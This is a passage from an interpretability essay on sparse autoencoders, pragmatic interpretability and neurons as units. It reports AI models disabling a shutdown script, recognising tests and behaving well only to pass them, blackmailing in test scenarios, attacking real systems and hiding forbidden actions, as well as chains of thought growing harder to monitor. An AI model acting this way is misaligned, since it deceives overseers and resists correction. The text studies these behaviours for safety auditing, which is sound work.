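The guarantee is hard to use for real SAEs. In a space of $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ directions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most $d+1$ and the guarantee covers at most $d/2$ active latents. Computing the spark is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a substitute that is easy to check. For $m$ active latents, every pair of directions must have an absolute cosine similarity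 below $1/(2m-1)$, which is about 0.013 when $m$ is 40. But random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an average of 0.043 for a dictionary with 40 active latents in a space of that size. Even a typical pair therefore fails the test. The codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

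Even when the spark guarantee holds, it only makes the codes unique for a given dictionary and does not determine which dictionary is right. In the coloured shapes example, the six directions for separate colours and shapes are all at right angles, so no set of them is dependent and every code is unique. The nine directions for combinations have a spark of 4, because blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square. That is more than enough to make codes with one active latent unique. Two different dictionaries therefore each give every activation exactly one code of the required sparsity and reconstruct the data perfectly.

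To fix the dictionary as well, one needs sufficiently varied data. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of the same size $K$ that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the data exactly with $k$ active latents. The theorem guarantees that some set of

$$n = k\binom{K}{k}^2$$

codes is rich enough to force the two dictionaries to agree, up to order and scale. For 16 latents with three active, $n$ is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the size that Gerasimov and colleagues used, it is roughly $10^{363}$. Less data can be enough in practice. With the smaller dictionary, Song and colleagues generated only 50,000 examples, and a TopK SAE still matched the true features at 0.97. But real SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly, and training does not always reach the best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima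 of the loss, where training can settle. So the theorem shows that an overcomplete dictionary can be unique in principle, and tells us little about whether a particular SAE is.

### Building more stable dictionaries

Nelson and colleagues tried to make the theory usable. They ask that latents which fire together point in nearly perpendicular directions, so that the length of a reconstruction is close to the length of its code:

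$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for some small $\delta$. In compressed sensing this is the restricted isometry property, and it has to hold for every sparse combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the sets of latents found by merging the active latents of any two inputs that actually occur, which makes it measurable. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition, have low reconstruction error on essentially all inputs, and see varied enough data, then both their dictionaries and their codes nearly coincide. (While later formalizing the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it.)

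They then let the TopK SAE's latents have negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the condition, and gave the encoder several steps to refine its answer. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the average similarity of matched directions rose from 0.61 to 0.999. The runs' codes also became almost identical. Of the latents active in either run for a given input, the share active in both rose from 11% to 99.7%.

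The gains on real activations were much smaller. For Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs had a dictionary similarity of 0.81 and a code overlap of 40%. With 40 active latents per run, two runs shared about 23. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 63%, or about 31 shared latents. Adding the penalty lowered it to 53%, and the full version, which had been nearly perfect on artificial data, reached only 38%. On standard benchmarks, the more stable SAEs were no better than ordinary ones at detecting known concepts. These results suggest that scores for the dictionary alone, such as PW-MCC, overstate how reproducible SAEs are. The codes still differed a lot at a dictionary score of about 0.8, and an auditor reads the codes as well as the directions.

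Another approach is to discourage large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering, which adds a latent's direction during text generation, moved the text towards the expected concept 13% of the time instead of 6%, counting only latents with a valid description. But about 90% of the latents died during training, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same latents. The penalty would help someone who wants a few dependable latents, but it is a poor choice for someone worried about what the dictionary leaves out.

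Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs to learn their latents in a fixed order, with the most important first. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the early latents were more consistent between seeds than in the comparison SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole was less consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the latents most likely to recur, and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It was far more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations about as well, which shows that greater stability need not reduce accuracy. However, the method requires training several SAEs, and it deliberately discards latents that only a few runs find.

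### Must the dictionary be reproducible, or only the conclusion?

One reply is that only the auditor's conclusion has to be reproducible, and two different dictionaries might support the same conclusion. Suppose that a network uses a plane in activation space to represent some dangerous topic, and that two SAEs describe the plane with different pairs of axes, so none of their latents match. If each auditor removes the whole plane from the activations, the two interventions are identical, and the auditors will agree about whether the plane matters for a given behaviour. Song and colleagues consider a related objection, that researchers should care more about circuits than about individual features, and answer that circuits built from inconsistent features are themselves suspect. That worry is fair when a circuit is defined by individual latents, but it has less force when the conclusion is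 about the plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that some instability is of this harmless kind. In an artificial example, they placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 within a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned latents for that part of the data still lay in similar subspaces from run to run. In GPT-2, the unstable latents also pointed into much the same region of activation space from one SAE to another. They seemed to matter less than the stable latents, because removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they fire. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

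Bhalla and colleagues explain why one should expect this. Language models seem to have curved features of the kind that Bricken and colleagues suspected. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" shifts the model's predictions smoothly. An SAE can cover such a loop with many latents that each cover a small part of it, and no way of dividing the loop is more correct than another. Bhalla and colleagues propose analyzing groups of latents instead of single latents, and they found such groups by measuring which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. An auditor could then report a conclusion about the group.

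How much this helps depends on the size of the region that the runs agree on. Agreement on a plane would be informative, but the region spanned by the unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59–65%). Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in that region says very little about it, and removing the entire region would wreck the model. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises from a choice of axes. They also measured the effect of removing latents on ordinary text, so a latent that matters greatly on a few unusual inputs would hardly have shown up.

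If groups do not always help, an auditor could rely only on latents that are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues found that an auditor can often identify these from a single training run. The best predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranks them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often they fire. Combining six such statistics raised this to 87%. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices.

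Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire, to test whether crowded latents recur only because some direction in a dense region of the second dictionary is always close enough to count as a match. The firing strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation, so the runs had found the same latents. This shows that a large part of the dictionary is reproducible latent by latent. The check covered only stable latents, so unstable ones could still be different axes for a shared region. The researchers also excluded latents that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, so the prediction is untested for many of the rare ones.

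Latents that fire on the same inputs can still have different effects on the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li subtracted one latent's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another seed's SAE. Li counted a conclusion about the first latent's effect as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs met this criterion, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs met it when Li shuffled the matches, so chance does not explain the successes. But in the worst setting, a conclusion about what a latent does would have survived retraining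 only about one time in eight.

Li's analysis also shows why matching by direction is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the edit takes place, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their patterns of firing agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The limit of half the original size corresponds to a value of 0.25. Two latents with identical directions and equal strength still miss it if $\rho$ is 0.8, since the value is then 0.4. And if $c$ is 0.7, the usual threshold for calling two latents the same, the value cannot fall below 0.51 even when they fire in perfect agreement. Comparing contributions at this layer predicted the full test correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs. So many of the latents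 that other studies count as shared would probably not support the same conclusion about an intervention.

The reply is therefore right in principle, but anyone who relies on it has to repeat the actual test with another seed, because a good score for the dictionary is not enough. A failed repetition does not necessarily refute a claim that a model contains something. If a latent passes a causal test in the first run, its absence from the second may only mean that the second SAE missed it. A failure to find something is harder to fix by retraining, because a latent that appears in 5% of runs will be absent from all of ten independent runs about 60% of the time.

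## The view that any adequate method will do

An auditor who repeats a test with several SAEs uses them only to get the test's result. Some researchers conclude that the auditor should use any method that gives a dependable result, whether that is an SAE, a probe or a well-chosen prompt. On this view, safety work does not need a canonical basis, and much of it does not need a dictionary.

The best-known statement of this position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Over the preceding year, the team had abandoned the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Their overriding aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, to turn out well, and they care little whether the work that helps still counts as mechanistic interpretability.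 Smith, the critic of the strong feature hypothesis, is a co-author.

### From a safety problem to a proxy task

A project of this kind starts with what Nanda and colleagues call a North Star, an intermediate goal that would make AGI safer. One example is getting models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. The models that matter most for this goal do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task that they can carry out on a current model and measure their success at. For this goal, the task could be to stop a current model from doing something it does only when it suspects a test.

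A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. Even a good proxy task can mislead people who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a poor benchmark yet miss every strategic lie.

The researchers then start with the simplest methods. They might reword the prompt, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), train a probe, or write the first words of the model's answer themselves, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. They turn to more complicated methods only when these fail.

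The DeepMind team followed this order when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Analysing the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, would have been expensive, so the researchers read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They stopped there, without having looked at a single activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.)

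Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Researchers need only predict what an intervention will do and then check. But Nanda and colleagues want the prediction to be about the model's behaviour, not the researchers' own tools. They consider the evidence weak when an SAE latent has causal effects and appears, from the texts on which it fires, to represent awareness of being tested. They consider it better when steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The steering result does not depend on whether the latent is a true feature.

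### Steering against evaluation awareness

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team used steering to partly suppress this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

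The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the simplest version of this method, researchers record the activation $x_{\text{test}}$ for a prompt that looks like a test and $x_{\text{real}}$ for one that looks like ordinary use. They then subtract a multiple of the difference while the model is working:

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v ,$$

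where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. No dictionary appears in these formulas. If a dictionary $D$ happens to reproduce both activations exactly, then $v = D(z_{\text{test}} - z_{\text{real}})$, and replacing $D$ with any other exact dictionary changes the codes but leaves $v$ the same. The intervention therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the right features.

The meaning of this result is less certain, because the vector $v$ contains every feature whose strength differs between the two prompts, and awareness of being tested may be only one of them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that $v$ might have included concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened but think it is important to check. They also mention that several steering vectors completely stopped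 the model from saying it might be in a test without leading it to blackmail anyone. Two vectors can therefore pass the same check and lead to different conclusions about the model. The 8% figure is evidence that the model can misbehave in these scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of research on them. In 2024, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to help suppress something as abstract as awareness of a test. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers need to compare methods on a task, because it is hard to predict which will work best.

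However, the example only partly fits their recommended procedure. They say it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey uses measurable tasks mainly to check findings at the end and is wary of letting them guide the research.

### Why two teams changed course

Nanda and colleagues gave two sets of reasons for abandoning full reverse-engineering. First, models had become more interesting to study. By 2025, models showed signs of scheming and of knowing when they were being tested, which earlier models had not, and researchers could also train models to have a specific flaw and then study it. Second, the team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years and particularly valued work that would pay off by then. But the team would have wanted frequent checks against measurable tasks even if AGI were 20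 years away.

The other was disappointment with their own field. SAEs still left considerable reconstruction error, with no sign that it would disappear. Larger SAEs picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise from overlapping features. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate and obscure what that component did. A model that works as an agent runs its network thousands of times, with random choices and calls to other software in between, so even a complete account of one run would explain only a small part of the agent's behaviour.

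The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, the researchers thought this had slowed them down. Zero error would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error above zero would make possible. They learned more when they used SAEs for specific tasks. SAEs were good at revealing things that no one was looking for, such as latents that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, a purpose-built dataset usually worked better. The team did not consider SAEs useless, but it cut back its work on them because the benefits did not justify the investment.

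Nanda and colleagues think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main patterns in their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible part. Nanda and colleagues accept strategies that ignore the tail or limit its influence. This is reasonable for explaining a particular behaviour, but the tail could contain a dangerous mechanism, which someone would need to rule out before claiming that the model has none.

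Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. The DeepMind post, which is more cautious, does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time, and it favors keeping the approach as one bet among several. But it says people should judge the approach like any other, by its results on tasks.

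A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote the enumerative aim, announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Such a complete account has proved difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

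Some of Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their thinking internally, people who read only what they write will miss more. Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to find out.

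These reasons complicate DeepMind's advice to begin with the chain of thought. That advice worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose written reasoning clearly showed its confusion. It will work less well for models that write down less of what they compute. For those models, the simplest adequate method may be one that examines activations.

Anthropic's new methods include tools that translate activations directly into text. They form the basis of monitors that the company already runs on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has adopted these methods in place of full decomposition, a goal it could not reach. That decision is good evidence that full decomposition is harder than the team had hoped, but it is weak evidence about whether safety will eventually require it, because the plan covers only the next 18 months.

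### Judging a decomposition by its use

Pragmatists can treat a decomposition of a network like a map. An underground map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, but it is the right map for changing trains, while a hiker needs contour lines. Both maps can be accurate about what they show, and neither is the one correct map of the city. Two dictionaries might likewise divide the same activations differently and each be right for some purpose. In line with this view, Leask and colleagues recommended choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

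One can make this more exact. Let $y(x)$ be the answer that a task requires for an activation $x$, such as whether the input contains something blue. A dictionary with codes $f(x)$ is adequate for the task if there is some rule $g$ for which

$$g(f(x)) \approx y(x)$$

on all the inputs that matter. In the coloured-shapes example, the dictionary of six separate colours and shapes has a latent for blue, and $g$ simply reads it. The dictionary of nine combinations has no such latent, but $g$ can add up the strengths of blue circle, blue square and blue triangle and divide by $\sqrt2$. The result is 1 for every blue shape and 0 for every other. Even the incomplete dictionary with no latent for triangles is adequate here, though it would be useless for detecting triangles.

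Under this definition, a dictionary that is adequate for every possible task must have one of the three properties of a canonical basis, completeness, because any information it lost could be what some task needs. It need not be unique or atomic, since the nine combinations keep all the information that the six parts do. But a dictionary that is far from atomic can make $g$ impractical. In the earlier example of ten attributes, a billion of the ten billion combinations would share any given colour, and a monitor for that colour would have to add up all of their latents.

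The definition requires someone to specify the task and the inputs in advance. This is easy for a monitor that looks for a known concept but much harder for an auditor looking for dangers nobody has described, who has no $y(x)$ to check the answers against. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it, but success shows only that the method finds flaws like the planted one.

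These arguments don't show that no canonical basis exists, and pragmatists don't need them to. Chemical elements exist, but a cook can tell whether a sauce is too salty without knowing which elements are in salt. A canonical basis for language models might likewise exist but be unnecessary for most safety tasks. It might also not exist, and some safety tasks might be impossible as a result. Evidence that SAEs fail to find canonical units therefore doesn't establish the pragmatists' position, and a proof that such units exist wouldn't refute it. A safety task on which a canonical basis would succeed and every other method fails would count against their position.

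### Do proxy tasks favour black-box methods?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, criticizes combining interpretability tools with pragmatic standards. It distinguishes judging research by whether it reveals something real about how a model works from judging it by whether it improves a chosen measure. Interpretability research is slow and expensive because it works with a model's internals, while black-box methods avoid that expense by using only inputs and outputs. The essay argues that if interpretability researchers must also beat black-box methods, only work that improves the measure will survive. Researchers would then be slower than pure pragmatists and less free than pure scientists. The essay advises them to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

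The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool for turning activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the text, and the describing model might add things that are not in the activation. The essay concludes that the tool explains no mechanism and could mislead a safety monitor. But this does not show that the tool fails in practice, because a fallible tool can be worth using if people know how often it is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and auditing agents that used the tool did better on a benchmark than those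 without it.

In the DeepMind post, Nanda and colleagues partly answer the broader charge. They ask for comparisons with simpler methods mainly when the contribution is a new method. When it is an insight into a model, they ask for a non-trivial prediction that comes true, and a finding can meet that standard without outperforming any black-box method. They would also accept it if black-box methods proved better, since their goal is safety and not the success of interpretability. Even so, they think insights into models very different from future systems are mostly useful as evidence about methods, which offers little encouragement to researchers who mainly want to understand how networks work.

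A more troubling possibility is that black-box methods work better on current models than they will on later ones. One commenter on the DeepMind post, who supported the general shift towards tasks, gave the example of writing the first words of a model's answer. This works very well for extracting secrets today, perhaps because models don't detect it, but a more capable model might. The commenter suggested testing this now by training knowledge of such attacks into models and then comparing black-box methods with methods that use activations. One of the post's authors agreed that an artificial model can be a good test of a specific, expected problem, but doubted that findings from exploring such models freely would generalise, and preferred real models that already show the problem. Lindsey's report on chains of thought supports the commenter's general concern, since the black-box method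 that DeepMind found very useful in 2025 was already less informative in some of the leading models of 2026.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which appeared four days after the DeepMind post, defends the goal of full understanding on related grounds. Knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to choose between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from outside, such as whether a model simply behaves well or does so because it has noticed the test. But Lindsey's team made progress on that case with one vector and very little knowledge of the mechanism. A commenter on the defence objected that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world, and no person could hold all of it in mind. This objection would also apply to a canonical basis if one person had to know every entry, but it has less force if people only need to look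 things up.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. If they had considered only projects with a clear path to practical results, they might never have started work on those theories.

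Nanda and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They agreed that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, disagreed among themselves about how much priority it deserved, and thought that some of the field should pursue it. But they expected that there was already too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. As a safeguard, they proposed exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. Researchers who saw signs of progress could continue, as long as they made that choice deliberately.

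Neither side has strong evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity paid off, so citing them leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. The DeepMind team has regrets about its SAE research, which more attention to tasks would probably have helped, but the evaluation-awareness result began with the kind of open question that Ngo wants to protect. Two weeks seems short for a question as basic as whether networks have natural units. Nanda and colleagues allow longer periods for some kinds of research, such as designing new network architectures, and could reasonably do the same for the search for natural units.

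Rohin Shah, whom Nanda and colleagues thank for shaping their views, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Shah thought that methods such as monitoring chains of thought could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had succeeded. Ngo wanted research that, if it worked, would provide that knowledge, and thought that relying on anything less was hoping to get lucky. Ngo was not arguing for a canonical basis in particular, but the guarantee that Olah hoped to get from a full list of features would be knowledge of this kind. The value of such a list therefore depends partly on whether reducing the risk is enough or whether people must also be able to show that a model is safe before using it.

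## The view that the network's own neurons are the right units

Researchers construct SAE latents and steering vectors, but the neurons in a network's MLP layers are already part of the network and are the same for everyone who studies it. Interpretability researchers largely gave up on neurons as units because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that they gave up too soon. If he is right, an auditor may not have to ask which learned dictionary is correct, because the neurons already serve as a dictionary.

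Arora, Wu and colleagues had returned to neurons before Cammarata did. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata's essay attracted far more attention, partly because Cammarata had helped build the case against neurons by co-writing *Zoom In* (2020) with Olah. That paper contains some of the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

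### What a neuron computes

The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Many current models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use a type of MLP called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has three learned vectors. If $x$ is the residual stream as it reaches the MLP, neuron $i$ compares it with a gate vector $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$ and computes a single number, its strength:

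$$a_i(x) = \text{SiLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)\,\langle u_i, x\rangle, \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is −4 and $\langle u_i, x\rangle$ is 2, the gate is nearly closed and the strength is only about −0.14. If $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is 4 instead, the strength is about 7.9, and changing $\langle u_i, x\rangle$ to −2 makes it about −7.9. A neuron can therefore fire strongly with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its poles and describe each one separately, so a model with a million neurons has two million poles to describe.

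The MLP then multiplies each strength by the neuron's third vector, its output vector $w_i$, and adds the results to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

An MLP's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation. An SAE's decoder has the same form, so the neurons are already a dictionary for the MLP's output. This dictionary has no reconstruction error, because the sum is the MLP's actual output.

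These directions are special because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. Without an activation function, an MLP would multiply its input by a matrix $A$ and the result by a matrix $B$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the product $(BM^{-1})(MA)$ equals $BA$, so infinitely many other sets of hidden units would compute the same thing. Dictionaries have the same freedom when reconstruction is their only constraint. The activation function removes this freedom from the MLP. For example, suppose two hidden units have values 3 and −3, and the activation function sets negative values to zero. The result is 3 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first changes the values to 0 and −4.24. The function then returns two zeros, and rotating the axes back cannot recover the 3.

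The obvious ways to change a SwiGLU layer without changing its computation are to reorder the neurons, or to multiply $u_i$ by a nonzero number and divide $w_i$ by the same number. (A negative number swaps the poles.) Uniqueness is defined up to exactly these differences in order and scale.

However, the activation function makes it possible for a network to align its features with its neurons but does not guarantee that it will. Whether trained networks do so is an empirical question, on which Cammarata disagrees with most earlier work.

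### Rereading the evidence for superposition

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, describes how his team re-examined it. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating images that made them fire as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images included whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network more as real images do, and also looked for images that drove the neuron's activation negative. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, and that round shapes drive its activation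 negative.

*Zoom In* gave another example, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads out that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera and feed both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that *Zoom In* described.

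This weakens the evidence for superposition in image models, but the neurons could still be the wrong units. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. For example, a network could store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two of its neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features without superposition.

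Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account, the things that share a neuron are related, even if the relation is hard to see in the trained network.

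That would help a reader understand a neuron, but someone monitoring it would still have to know about "do it yourself" as well as "iy". A chain of small steps can also connect almost any two things, so such an explanation is convincing only if somebody has observed the steps. Cammarata observed some of these steps by retraining InceptionV1 and following the least legible neurons that turned up, and found that they took on related concepts rather than collecting unrelated ones at random.

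Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata reports that the ten neurons were broader but still readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. The superposition hypothesis seems to predict neurons that mix unrelated features instead. The result may not carry over to language models, because curves appear in almost every photograph, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used superposition only when features were rare. Rare concepts in a language model would be a harder test.

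Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting neurons in InceptionV1's deep layers to the network's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data.

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things, and that roughly 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

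Cammarata attaches many caveats to the 90% figure and included it only because early readers wanted a number. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when they fired strongly. That standard is more lenient than having one job, because a neuron with several related jobs can meet it.

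*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports mixed reactions from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton's number and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because one can know what most parts of a machine respond to and still have little idea how they produce its behaviour. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

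### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

More technical evidence came in November 2026 from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model than Cammarata's main example. Cammarata is a co-author, so the study is not an independent check. The team looked for three problems that would make neurons unusable as units: single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, they might fire on inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

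Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In each layer, a router activates only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct token would typically fall by about 6% of its previous value.

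So only a small share of these neurons matters much for any one token. The others may still be useful, because a different set is weak for each token. The loss is also an average, so a large effect on a few unusual tokens would hardly change it.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, for example, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions.

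To test whether people could put these functions into words, they had AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a short description of it. Another model, the judge, used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that linked the neuron only to Colorado would let the judge do well even if the neuron responded to every mountain state. Even a judge with high accuracy can produce many false positives when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages and the judge is right about 95% of both the firing and non-firing passages, it will find nine or ten of the true cases and wrongly flag about 500 others.

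A more demanding test required predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token from its description. The researchers removed a neuron, measured how much the model's loss rose, and then substituted the predicted strengths. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could undo. For example, if removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute would undo 0.008 of this, the predicted strengths would undo about 0.0058.

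Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description has captured what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and it would help an auditor find extreme inputs without waiting for them to occur.

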